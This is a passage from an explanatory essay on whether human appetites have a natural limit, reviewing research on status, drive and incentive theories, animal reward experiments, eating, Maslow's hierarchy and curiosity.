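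The curve may have been much steeper at the very top of some societies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that sultans, kings and emperors in premodern states could control access to large numbers of women. But such states are recent in evolutionary terms and few men ruled them, so these cases are weak evidence about the appetites everyone else inherited.

### Costs as a reason to stop

Striving takes time, makes enemies and can get people killed. Natural selection should therefore favor an appetite that stops when the lost time and danger from a little more striving outweigh the benefit, even if more striving would always bring some benefit.

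Suppose *x* units of rank bring a man 2 ln *x* extra children but lose him 0.2*x* through injuries, feuds and neglect of his family. His net gain, 2 ln *x* − 0.2*x*, peaks at *x* = 10. Beyond that point, each further unit of rank loses him more children than it brings. If the loss falls to 0.02*x*, the peak moves to *x* = 100.

High rank can have serious drawbacks for humans because people gang up on bullies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that this may be one reason status increases reproductive success less in human males than in other male primates. They add that where children depend heavily on inherited wealth, parents may have fewer of them to maintain the family's status.

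*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) describes status as part of an exchange in which people defer to someone whose abilities seem likely to help them. A person who claims more status than the group thinks they deserve may lose the deference they had.

Among the Tsimane, who forage and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, high-status men have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and less respiratory illness than other men, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. High rank therefore does not seem to harm their health. But healthy men may find it easier to gain rank, and the comparison doesn't separate out the men who competed for high rank and failed.

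As with paid work, people who stop striving for status may still want more of it. Selection could favour either an appetite for status that fades above a certain level or an endless one that fatigue, fear and shame outweigh, since both make a person stop at about the same point.

### Modern fortunes and evolved rules

Evidence from Sweden and Japan complicates critics' common objection that rich people today do not turn their money into large families. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used Swedish registers to add up the working-life incomes of people born between 1940 and 1970. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort, while among women the relationship changed from negative to positive. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that among Japanese men born from 1971 to 1975, the chance of having any children, and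 of having three or more, also rose step by step with income.

Lotteries can test whether money itself affects fatherhood because chance decides who wins, whereas men with higher incomes might be more likely to become fathers only because they are healthier or more sociable. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that large wins made Swedish men more likely to marry and increased their fertility, but had no clear effect on women's fertility.

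Still, nobody in these studies has nearly as many children as a large fortune could support. Kolk, quoted in *Income And Fertility In Sweden Buck International Trends*, says that the richest men don't have a lot of children, but more often two, three or four. If people wanted wealth in order to have more descendants, the very rich would have more children.

The usual reply is that people inherit appetites and rules of thumb, not a wish for descendants. Contraception now lets them satisfy the appetite for sex without having babies, and they may likewise pursue status without having more children. This seems right, and Rayo and Becker make the same assumption when they restrict their theory to adaptations that arose among hunter-gatherers and persist today. But it also weakens the argument for limitless appetite, because if people can satisfy an appetite without leaving more descendants, the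 benefits of wealth today are weak evidence of whether the appetite for it has a limit.

The reply also suggests a different reason why a limit might be missing, which is that selection can build a stopping point only if ancestors often went past the useful amount and were harmed by it. Foragers beside a river could easily drink too much, but none of them could acquire a thousand times more storable goods than they needed. The desire to acquire may therefore have no stopping point at that level, even if such wealth never helped anyone leave more descendants.

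If such a wish were universal, most people should recognise it in themselves. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, asked 2,367 Dutch people how far they agreed with statements such as "I always want more". The average answer was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). People may understate their greed because others condemn it, but the result does not suggest most people experience their wants as endless.

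Greedier respondents also had fewer children, with a correlation of −0.19, which seems to count against the idea that limitless wanting increases reproductive success. However, age may explain much of the link, because older people were less greedy and have had more time to have children.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Evolutionary theorists can explain either result after the fact, by saying that having more was always an advantage if people never stop, or by citing the harms of excess if they do. Anderson and colleagues point out that present-day rewards, such as influence and better access to scarce resources, would give people reason to seek status anyway, so the desire for it may not need an evolutionary explanation. The accounts are useful only where they predict different behaviour.

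| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More always paid | People accept further allies, rank or wealth at any level if it costs them nothing | People turn down gains that are free and safe |
| Costs set the limit | People stop striving when it becomes riskier and resume when it becomes safer | Changes in cost make no difference |
| The benchmark moves | Pleasure at a gain and distress at a loss both fade, and a neighbour's new wealth hurts more than old wealth | Gains and losses affect happiness permanently |
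| No brake evolved | People have a limit for things their ancestors could have in excess, but not for money | Wanting stops at large sums of money too |

More than one of these accounts could be true at once. A person might have a moving benchmark for income and also stop working when the hours become too long. Experiments on status can test whether people want to outrank others when nothing else depends on it. But when people turn down status offered for nothing, their reasons are hard to interpret, because high rank attracts rivals and obligations however a person gained it.

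## Experiments on animals and people whose needs are already met

According to Hull's theory, an animal with no bodily deficit should not act, and an outcome that does not reduce a deficit should not reward it. From 1950, psychologists tested both predictions, mostly on rats and monkeys.

### Rewards that leave the need unmet

In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby ran one of the saccharin experiments that helped persuade Hull to revise his theory. Hungry rats learned a response to obtain a saccharin solution, although drinking it did not reduce their need for food. They kept responding. If they had liked sweetness only because it usually comes with nourishment, they should have lost interest when none followed. In a later experiment, rats that drank saccharin on 165 successive days liked it as much at the end as at the start.

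Hull's explanation, that the liquid eased hunger pangs, doesn't apply to sex. In 1951 Sheffield, Wulff and Backer let male rats that had never mated run to a female in heat. The experimenters let the males mount her but removed them before they ejaculated, when their arousal was presumably higher than at the start. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* reports that the males that mounted eagerly learned well and those with little interest learned poorly. Sheffield concluded that the reward was performing the act itself, whether eating, drinking or mating, rather than ending a drive.

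Completing the act seems to make mating more rewarding. In a place-preference test, researchers give an animal an experience in one compartment and later see whether it chooses to spend time there. *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents*, a review of such tests, reports that male rats come to prefer a compartment where they have mated without ejaculating, though ejaculation seems to be more effective at producing this preference. Mounting without penetration does not produce it. Sexual motivation also falls, at least temporarily, after ejaculation. In *Ovarian Hormones Mediate Changes in Adaptive Choice and Motivation in Female Rats*, females worked less for access to a male in the three trials after he had ejaculated.

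Rats would work to switch on a weak current from electrodes in certain parts of their brains. Olds (1958), who had helped discover the effect, wrote that it greatly weakened the theory that reward is the reduction of a drive. The same electrodes could make rats start eating, drinking or mating. Under Hull's theory, a current that made a rat hungrier should have punished it, and a rewarding current should have stopped it eating. Berridge considers this perhaps the most compelling reason psychologists gave up drive theory.

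### Working to look, handle and listen

The experiments with saccharin and interrupted mating show that a reward doesn't have to relieve a need, but the rats in them were hungry or aroused. Experiments on monkeys came closer to testing animals that lacked nothing obvious. In 1950 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with parts such as pins, hooks and hasps, and they learned to take it apart without a food reward. In another experiment, monkeys faced a board of red and green screw eyes, and only the red ones could be removed. Within a few sessions the monkeys reached for the red ones and mostly left the green ones alone, though their only reward was a few seconds of handling the piece they had removed.

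Robert Butler reported in 1953 that monkeys would also work for a view. He put each monkey in a closed box with two small doors, one marked yellow and the other blue. If the monkey pushed the door with the correct colour, it could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to push. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook illustration based on later work by Butler and Harlow, notes that a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit. Monkeys would also press one of two levers to hear 12 seconds of sound from the room where the rest of their colony lived, and they changed levers when the experimenters moved the sound to the other one.

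A defender of drive theory can say that these monkeys did have a need, for stimulation. But one could invent a drive this way for anything an animal or person will work for. Children will learn a task to earn a turn on a pinball machine, and nobody wants to propose a pinball drive. For a stimulation drive, there is further evidence. According to *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article on this research, monkeys were confined in an empty lighted box for two, four or eight hours, and the longer they had been confined, the more often they opened a viewing door. Animals in the dark press a lever for flashes of light, but they press less as the session goes on, if the box is already bright, or if they have just seen a flashing light. Rats that control the lighting of their own cage give themselves nearly the same amount of light every day. That looks like regulation, though no physiologist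 of Cannon's time would have listed light among the quantities that animals regulate.

Interest in any one object also fades. A rat investigates a new object in its cage eagerly, but much less after the first few minutes. Chimpanzees soon tire of a new object too. A different object revives the investigation at once. *Learning and satiation of response in intrinsically motivated complex puzzle performance by monkeys*, one of Harlow's 1950 papers, is the classic demonstration of behaviour without a bodily need, but it was also partly a study of how that behaviour declines. His monkeys were still persistent, and monkeys in such experiments have handled devices throughout a ten-hour session.

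### Working for food beside free food

Many animals will work for food even when they can eat the same food freely, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. In 1963 Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for pellets and then put a dish of 250 free pellets in the box. Even so, 44% of them got more than half of their food from the lever. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain when identical grain was freely available, and concluded that producing food can be rewarding in itself.

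The behaviour is common but often weaker than its reputation. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, gave 38 dogs half of each meal on a tray and half hidden in a fabric mat that they had to search with their noses. The dogs were willing to search the mat while food remained on the tray, but did not prefer it to the tray. Dogs whose owners rated them as fatter went to the mat first more often. Cats are even less willing to work for food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, tested 17 pet cats. Five worked for food first at least once, but none preferred to.

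Hunger makes animals choose more practically. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, offered 12 birds pairs of food containers that differed in difficulty. The hardest one buried the grain in wood shavings under plastic wrap. When the birds had not been deprived of food, they went first to the harder container 31 times and to the easier one 25 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. After four or eight hours without food, they spent less of their time at the hardest container when free food was available. They also became less likely to ignore both containers, which they did in 16 of 72 trials when not deprived, 5 of 72 after four hours without food, and none after eight.

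Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argue that animals work for food they could get for free because doing so gives them information. A feeding place that is poor today may be the best one tomorrow, so an animal that is not very hungry benefits from checking it. The budgerigars fit this account fairly well, since they spent time at the hardest container in 99 trials and failed to get any food from it in 56 of them. Domestic egg-laying hens, which people have fed for many generations, also contrafreeload less than the wild junglefowl they descend from.

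Another possibility is that the work relieves boredom. For *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, Coburn and Tarte raised eight rats in either bare or enriched surroundings. The rats from bare surroundings quickly learned to press the lever and kept preferring it to free food. The others hardly pressed it even when the free food was gone, which means they had never learned how it worked. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which source they would have preferred if they had known about both.

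On either explanation, contrafreeloading is evidence about working, not about wanting more food. The animals worked more than they had to for an ordinary meal, much as a rich person might keep a job without wanting the salary, but they didn't go on eating without limit.

### What drive theory got right

Hull's defenders had good evidence that relieving a deficit is sometimes enough to reward an animal. Neal Miller and Marion Kessen trained rats to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. Some rats drank milk when they chose correctly, and others received it through a tube into the stomach. Both groups learned, though the drinkers learned faster. A third group, which received salt water by tube, did worst, so a full stomach cannot have been the reward for the rats given milk by tube.

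Food in the stomach can also change which flavours animals prefer. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then put liquid food into their stomachs, and the rats came to prefer that flavour. Sweetness without nourishment is also a weaker reward than the saccharin experiments suggested. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer something and consume more of it but, unlike sugar, did not make them work harder for it over time.

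Still, food that bypasses the mouth is a poor reward by itself. Rats that could feed themselves only by pressing a bar for stomach infusions took in about 30% of their normal calories, and in some studies they did not press at all. In one experiment, rats learned to press when each infusion came with a mouthful of saccharin, although saccharin alone had not been enough. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in the stomach and ran to one where they could drink it.

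Berridge also cites dogs that received a full day's calories directly into a vein. They went on eating their usual meals and soon became obese. He takes this to show that removing a drive does not even satiate. That may go too far, because nutrients in a vein do not produce the signals an animal gets when food stretches its stomach and passes through its gut. The dogs show only that calories in the blood are not enough to end a meal.

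Neuroscientists have since reopened the argument by controlling hunger directly. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become active when an animal lacks food, and switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports that mice avoided flavours they had tasted while these neurons were switched on, and came to prefer flavours they had tasted while the neurons were silenced. Silencing the neurons gave the mice no food, so the learned preference is close to a pure case of reward by drive reduction.

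Two other findings limit what relief from hunger can explain. Berridge points to an experiment in which mice worked to turn their AgRP neurons on, which they should not do if hunger is simply unpleasant. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded these neurons in hungry mice and saw their activity drop within seconds of the mouse detecting food, before it had eaten anything. Relief from hunger could therefore reward a mouse for finding food, but it comes too early to reward eating.

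### The incentive account

Most psychologists replaced drive theory with the view that expected rewards pull animals to act. They call such a pull an incentive. Hunger still matters on this view, but mainly because it makes food more attractive.

Researchers can test the two theories against each other by training a rat to associate a place with hunger. If an unpleasant drive causes eating, the place should bring back some of the drive and the rat should eat more there. Rats generally don't, but a signal that accompanied the chance to eat when they were hungry can later start them eating when they are no longer hungry.

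The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's own attraction. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the strength of this attraction depends on the body's current state. Physiologists already knew this about rewards themselves: food tastes better to a hungry person, and warmth feels better to a cold one. In Beck and Ellis's *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, hungry rats pressed a bar about 28 times for strong sugar solution and 8 times for water near the start of a session. Thirst made water more attractive.

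An experiment with salt shows how sudden the change can be. Researchers repeatedly showed rats a metal lever and then squirted a solution about three times saltier than the ocean into their mouths. The rats found it disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. They had no pleasant memories of the lever, so the sodium shortage had directly made it attractive.

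Cue and state seem to combine in the same way in people. In one study, participants saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty participants who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it, while those who had seen angry faces poured, drank and offered less. The faces had no such effect on participants who weren't thirsty.

Hull's 1952 formula also multiplied incentive by drive, so the two theories are more alike than the history suggests. They differ over what happens when the deficit reaches zero. Suppose a food's score is its attractiveness multiplied by a bodily state, and a person eats whenever the score is above 5. Bread has an attractiveness of 10 and cake 40. Before dinner the bodily state is 1, so both foods score well above 5. After dinner Hull would put it at 0 and predict that the person eats neither. If it falls only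 to 0.2, bread scores 2 and cake scores 8, so the person refuses more bread but accepts cake. After a slice or two it might fall to 0.1, so cake scores 4 and the person stops.

On the incentive account, an attractive food can make a person eat more than they need, but the eating still ends. It would continue without limit only if hunger stopped falling or the food's attractiveness rose as fast as hunger fell. Even strong stimulation of the brain does not produce constant wanting. After researchers injected amphetamine into a reward area of rats' brains, dopamine stayed high for an hour, but the rats' efforts surged only when a cue for the reward appeared and died down within about a minute of the cue's removal.

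### Why variety makes people eat more

People who have had enough of one food often still want another. This effect is called sensory-specific satiety. As a person eats a food, its pleasantness falls more than that of foods they have not eaten. Much of this drop happens within minutes, too early for digestion to explain.

In *Variety in a meal enhances food intake in man* (1981), the psychologist Barbara Rolls, with Rowe and other colleagues, served people sandwiches in four successive courses. People ate about a third more when each course had a different filling than when all four had the same one. They also ate nearly 20% more when given three yoghurts that differed in flavour, colour and texture than when given only one. When the yoghurts differed only in flavour, people did not reliably eat more.

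Larger contrasts between foods had larger effects. In *Pleasantness changes and food intake in a varied four-course meal* (1984), Rolls, van Duijvenvoorde and Rolls served people either four courses of sausages, bread and butter, a chocolate dessert and bananas, or four courses of only one of these foods. People ate 44% more food by weight and 60% more calories when the meal was varied.

Marshall described this pattern for wants in general, in which each want has a limit but the variety of wants has no end. The chimpanzee that tires of one object and picks up the next behaves similarly. But all the dishes in a meal fill the same stomach, so a diner eventually has to stop, however varied the meal. A person who buys a boat after a house faces no such bodily limit.

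### Ultra-processed food

Rolls measured single meals, whereas *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) followed 20 adults living in a hospital research ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and other nutrients. They offered about twice as much food as participants needed and let them eat as much or as little as they liked.

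Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kilograms. They rated the two diets as similarly pleasant, so greater enjoyment is not an obvious explanation. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they may have eaten more before the signals of fullness took effect.

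A longer trial had a milder result. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, delivered food to 55 adults in England, who spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. Participants lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Processing therefore seems to raise the amount people eat before they stop, by more or less depending on the food, but it doesn't remove the stopping point. Trials of two and eight weeks are too short to show where a person's weight would settle.

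### Sugar after a full meal

A brain circuit in mice may help explain the appeal of dessert. Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, studied hypothalamic cells called POMC neurons, which become active after a meal and reduce eating. They found that these cells also release an opioid, a natural relative of morphine, into the nearby thalamus, and that this increases the appetite for sugar. Blocking the pathway made full mice eat less sugar but did not have this effect in hungry mice.

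This is hard to explain if fullness is just the absence of hunger, because here a signal of fullness starts an appetite. That response may have helped ancestors who rarely found sugar and could store it as fat. But the finding concerns one kind of food, and the mice did not eat sugar indefinitely. The researchers also scanned the brains of people tasting a sugar solution and saw a response in the corresponding region, but a scan cannot show that the pathway makes people order dessert.

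### What GLP-1 drugs change

GLP-1 is a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Drugs such as semaglutide imitate it, and tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Doctors prescribe these drugs for diabetes and obesity. Researchers can also use them to alter the body's fullness signals for months and observe what happens to the desire for food.

In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* (Martin, Carmichael and colleagues, 2025), people who had taken tirzepatide for three weeks ate about 525 fewer calories than those on a placebo at a lunch where they could eat as much as they wanted. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and less temptation from food around them. The incentive account predicts this combination, because a change in bodily state should weaken the pull of every food cue at once.

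The appetite for very tasty food may partly recover during treatment with semaglutide. In *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety* (2025), Zhu, Gong and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in mice respond to tasty food during a meal and keep the mice eating. Semaglutide at first weakened this response, but with repeated doses both the response and the mice's appetite for tasty food returned. Silencing the neurons whenever the mice ate reduced that appetite again.

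The drugs' effects extend beyond food. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues gave 48 adults low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The semaglutide group had weaker cravings for alcohol and drank less on the days they drank, but did not drink on fewer days. No comparable trial shows whether such a drug changes the wish for money or status.

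People regain weight when they stop taking weight-loss drugs. West and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, combined 37 studies and estimated an average regain of 0.4 kilograms a month, which would return people to their starting weight in a little under two years. The drugs seem to reduce how much food is enough, but only while people take them.

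## Deficiency needs, growth needs and curiosity

A meal ends hunger for a few hours. The American psychologist Abraham Maslow thought that people could satisfy their needs for safety, love and esteem in much the same way, but that the wish to develop one's abilities grows stronger as a person acts on it. If he was right, only some human motives have a natural point of enough.

### Maslow's two kinds of need

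Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, arranged needs in order of urgency, from bodily needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualization, his term for becoming everything one is capable of becoming. A starving person thinks only of food. Once they eat regularly, hunger stops directing their behaviour and the next need takes over. Maslow wrote that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want", but he also called man "a perpetually wanting animal", because in his theory another want replaces each one that is satisfied.

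Maslow did not think that a person had to meet one need completely before feeling the next. To illustrate, he guessed that the average citizen was 85% satisfied in bodily needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualization. He also thought that people's targets could fall, so that someone who has been unemployed for years may be content for the rest of their life with enough to eat.

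In a later essay on deficiency and growth motivation, Maslow separated needs that fade when met from needs that grow. A deficiency need is like the need for a vitamin. Going without the vitamin makes a person ill, supplying it cures them, and a healthy person doesn't notice the need. Growth needs have no such end point. Someone learning the violin or trying to become a good doctor wants more as they improve, and enjoys the wanting. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the thirst for knowledge as an example of a self-reinforcing need.

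Maslow's evidence came from psychotherapy and from a study of people he judged to be self-actualizing. He picked them from among his acquaintances and from public and historical figures, after screening 3,000 college students and finding only one who qualified. He chose people for making full use of their talents, which ruled out anyone whose appetite for growth had faded, so it is not surprising that the people he studied still wanted to grow. He warned that the findings would be unreliable until someone else repeated the study.

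Maslow placed esteem among the deficiency needs, including the wish for achievement and the wish for reputation or prestige. The wish for status should therefore fade in anyone who feels securely respected, and his later essay describes growth-motivated people as caring less about honours and prestige. Russell, by contrast, thought that satisfying vanity makes it grow.

A celebrity who still craves applause does not quite refute Maslow, who could say that the celebrity is still short of love or of real self-respect. He held that self-esteem is secure only when it rests on real ability and deserved respect, and that some people try to look powerful because they want to be loved. But this explanation is as circular as a set point for wealth unless someone can detect the shortage separately from the craving. His account of the desire for savings as an expression of the need for safety has the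 same problem.

### Tests of the hierarchy

In *Maslow Reconsidered*, Wahba and Bridwell (1976) reviewed the research on Maslow's theory, most of it on people at work. Ten studies used factor analysis, a statistical method that checks whether answers to questions about the same supposed need rise and fall together. In three others, people ranked their needs. Together, these studies only partly supported Maslow's list of needs and its order.

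The review also covered the two claims that matter most for satiation. The first is that people care most about the need they have met least. Studies that compared people at a single time found no clear evidence of this, except for self-actualization. The second is that meeting a need weakens it and strengthens the next one in the hierarchy. Studies that followed people over time found no support for this.

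These results are stronger evidence against the hierarchy than against satiation. Nearly all the employees already had food, income and some standing, so studying them could reveal little about what happens when a person first gets enough. Comparing different people can also hide a limit. Suppose Anna has eight friends and would be content with ten, while Ben has three and is content. Anna has more friends than Ben, but only she wants another. A survey of the two would therefore suggest that having friends increases the wish for them, even though both people have a point of enough.

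*Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011) used a much broader sample of 60,865 people in 123 countries. The Gallup World Poll had asked them about food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People who had met more of these needs tended to be happier. Food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives overall, while social support and respect mattered most for day-to-day enjoyment. Each need's link to happiness depended little on whether the person had met the others.

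Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the findings suggested Maslow was "largely correct", although people could report good relationships and self-actualization without having fully met their basic needs. That supports Maslow's list of needs better than his account of how meeting one need leads to the next. Tay and Diener measured how happy people were, not what they wanted, so their results cannot show whether a person who has won respect stops seeking it.

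Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) revised Maslow's hierarchy on evolutionary grounds in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*. They removed self-actualization as a separate need, arguing that much of what Maslow put under it, such as artistic creation, can bring status and attract mates. They put finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children at the top. They drew the levels as overlapping because the right cue can revive a motive that a person has already satisfied. For example, a well-protected adult who hears footsteps behind them at night wants safety again at once.

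This revision of Maslow's hierarchy weakens the idea that growth needs are a distinct class with no limit. A musician's endless practice might reflect an appetite for status. If so, and if Maslow was right that the need for esteem can be satisfied, the practice should stop once the musician's status is secure. But people don't necessarily want the thing an appetite evolved to bring them. The musician may want only to play better, and so could keep practising after that point.

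### Whether psychological needs work like hunger

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, has largely replaced Maslow's hierarchy in research on psychological needs. Deci and Ryan regard three needs as requirements for wellbeing, in no particular order: autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own; competence, the sense of being effective; and relatedness, the sense of being close to others.

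People can need something without being motivated to seek it. Someone short of vitamin D, for example, doesn't crave it. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015), Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied reported greater wellbeing, and the link was about as strong in people who said they had little desire for these experiences. All three thus seem to benefit people whether or not they want them.

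If a need works like hunger, people should also want the needed experience more when they lack it and less when they have enough. Sheldon and Gunz (2009) tested the first prediction in *Psychological Needs as Basic Motives, Not Just Experiential Requirements* and found that people who felt a lack of one of these experiences tended to want more of it. In *A Two-Process View of Facebook Use and Relatedness Need-Satisfaction*, Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011) also looked at behaviour. They asked people to stay off Facebook for 48 hours, and those who came to feel more disconnected during that time used it more in the next 48 hours.

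Neither finding shows what happens when people have plenty. The best evidence on that concerns relatedness. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that people need a few stable, caring relationships and that further ones bring less and less benefit. They noted that people mostly prefer a few close friends to many casual ones, and that students had most of their meaningful interactions with the same six or so people. However, students have limited time, and might have liked more close friends if friendship took no effort.

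DeWall, Baumeister and Vohs (2008) dealt with this problem more directly in *Satiated with Belongingness?* In seven experiments they led some people to feel socially accepted and others to feel rejected, then gave them tasks that required self-control. Rejected people usually did badly, but they did well if they believed the task measured their ability to get along with others. Accepted people who believed this did relatively badly. Offering them cash restored their performance, so they were able to do the task but apparently unwilling to work for more acceptance. A sated animal responds similarly when offered more food. But each experiment lasted only one laboratory session, and a person who has had enough acceptance for an afternoon may want more next week.

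Experiments on isolation also suggest that the need for company resembles hunger. Tomova, Wang and colleagues kept 40 adults alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another (*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, 2020). After isolation, pictures of people socialising activated a region of the midbrain that responds to rewards, much as pictures of food did after fasting.

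Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found something closer to a stopping mechanism in mice. One group of neurons, which became active when a mouse was alone, promoted seeking company. A second group, which became active when the mouse rejoined others, promoted social satiety. The presence of other mice did not satisfy the need without touch. Human friendship involves much more than contact, but the circuit shows that a social motive can have its own stopping mechanism.

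### What people can report about having enough

Much of this research depends on asking people what they have and what they want. Their answers can show that wanting rises when something is missing, or that a person feels content today.

People's statements about how much would be enough are a poor guide to how they will feel after a large gain. Maslow described a starving man who believes that a guaranteed supply of food would make him perfectly happy and that he would never want anything else. He is sincere but wrong about what he will want once he has eaten. A questionnaire would record his forecast as a finite point of enough.

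Rating scales also can't reliably show whether a motive has a point of enough. If someone rates their wish to learn as 7 out of 7 both before and after a university course, the wish may have grown, but the scale can't record the increase. A rating of 4 doesn't mean that they will stop at a particular amount, because a mild wish can continue indefinitely. Offering people more of a thing is a better test, and this is easy in experiments on curiosity because providing an answer to a question takes almost no money or effort.

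### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

Harlow's and Butler's monkeys worked for the chance to handle or look at things, but their interest in each thing faded. Human curiosity also attaches to particular questions, but it can outlast any one of them. Maslow tentatively proposed a basic desire to know and a further desire to understand. He observed that people who have learned something go on to seek both finer detail and a broader picture, but admitted that he had clinical evidence of this only in intelligent people. He also thought people seek knowledge partly for safety, and that kind of curiosity should end when they understand the danger.

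George Loewenstein (1994), in *The Psychology of Curiosity*, treated curiosity as a deficiency instead. He argued that it arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a deprivation, and getting the missing information removes that feeling. A person waiting to hear who won a match stops being curious about the result once they hear it.

Curiosity about a gap in knowledge depends on whether the person is attending to it. Loewenstein compared someone who knows the capitals of 3 of the 50 American states with someone who knows 47. The first is likely to focus on the three they know, while the second focuses on the three they don't know and is more curious about them. In an experiment he described, people clicked on covered squares to reveal what was underneath. They uncovered more squares when each hid part of a picture of a single animal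 than when each hid a different animal. With the single animal, each click made the missing parts of the picture more noticeable.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, asked people trivia questions and had them rate both their confidence in their guess and their curiosity about the answer. Curiosity was highest at middling confidence. A simple formula for this pattern is

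*C* = *P*(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *C* is their curiosity on an arbitrary scale. At a confidence of 0.1 the formula gives 0.09, at 0.5 it gives 0.25, and at 0.9 it gives 0.09 again. Once the person is certain, it gives zero. People also spent more of a limited supply of tokens, or waited longer, for the answers they were more curious about, so the ratings predicted what they would give up.

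Like hunger, curiosity about a single question goes away once it is satisfied. But while having no food makes people very hungry, knowing nothing about a subject may leave them with no curiosity about it, because they need some knowledge before they can notice what is missing.

Curiosity does not always peak when people are half sure of an answer. In *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity*, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom (2017) found that people were especially keen to see an answer they felt they were about to remember. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths (2020) argued that people are curious about whatever would make their knowledge most useful. In some settings that means questions they are half sure about, and in others those they know least about. Their experiments confirmed that the pattern changed with the setting.

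### Learning progress

A person with many unanswered questions has to choose which to pursue. One theory is that learners prefer the activities in which they are improving fastest. This improvement, called learning progress, is defined as the recent fall in a learner's errors. Computer scientists developed the theory partly to build robots that explore.

| Activity | Error rate last week | Error rate this week | Learning progress |
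|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Guessing coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| A new language, early on | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| The same language, much later | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

The learner in this invented example ignores addition, which they have mastered, and coin tosses, which nobody can learn to predict. They study the language eagerly until their progress slows and another activity becomes more attractive. A learner who sought only uncertainty would keep watching the coin tosses, because their outcome is always uncertain.

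Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among four learning games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. People's choices depended on how fast they were improving as well as on how often they were right. They did not always choose the game where they were progressing most, and some who had been told to aim for learning kept working on the impossible one. Still, progress seems to be part of what keeps people at a task.

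On this theory, interest in any one activity reaches its limit when the learner stops improving. The desire to learn continues only if there is something else to get better at. Maslow's violinist can go on for decades because a new piece, or a higher standard of playing, gives them more room to improve.

### Why answers lead to more questions

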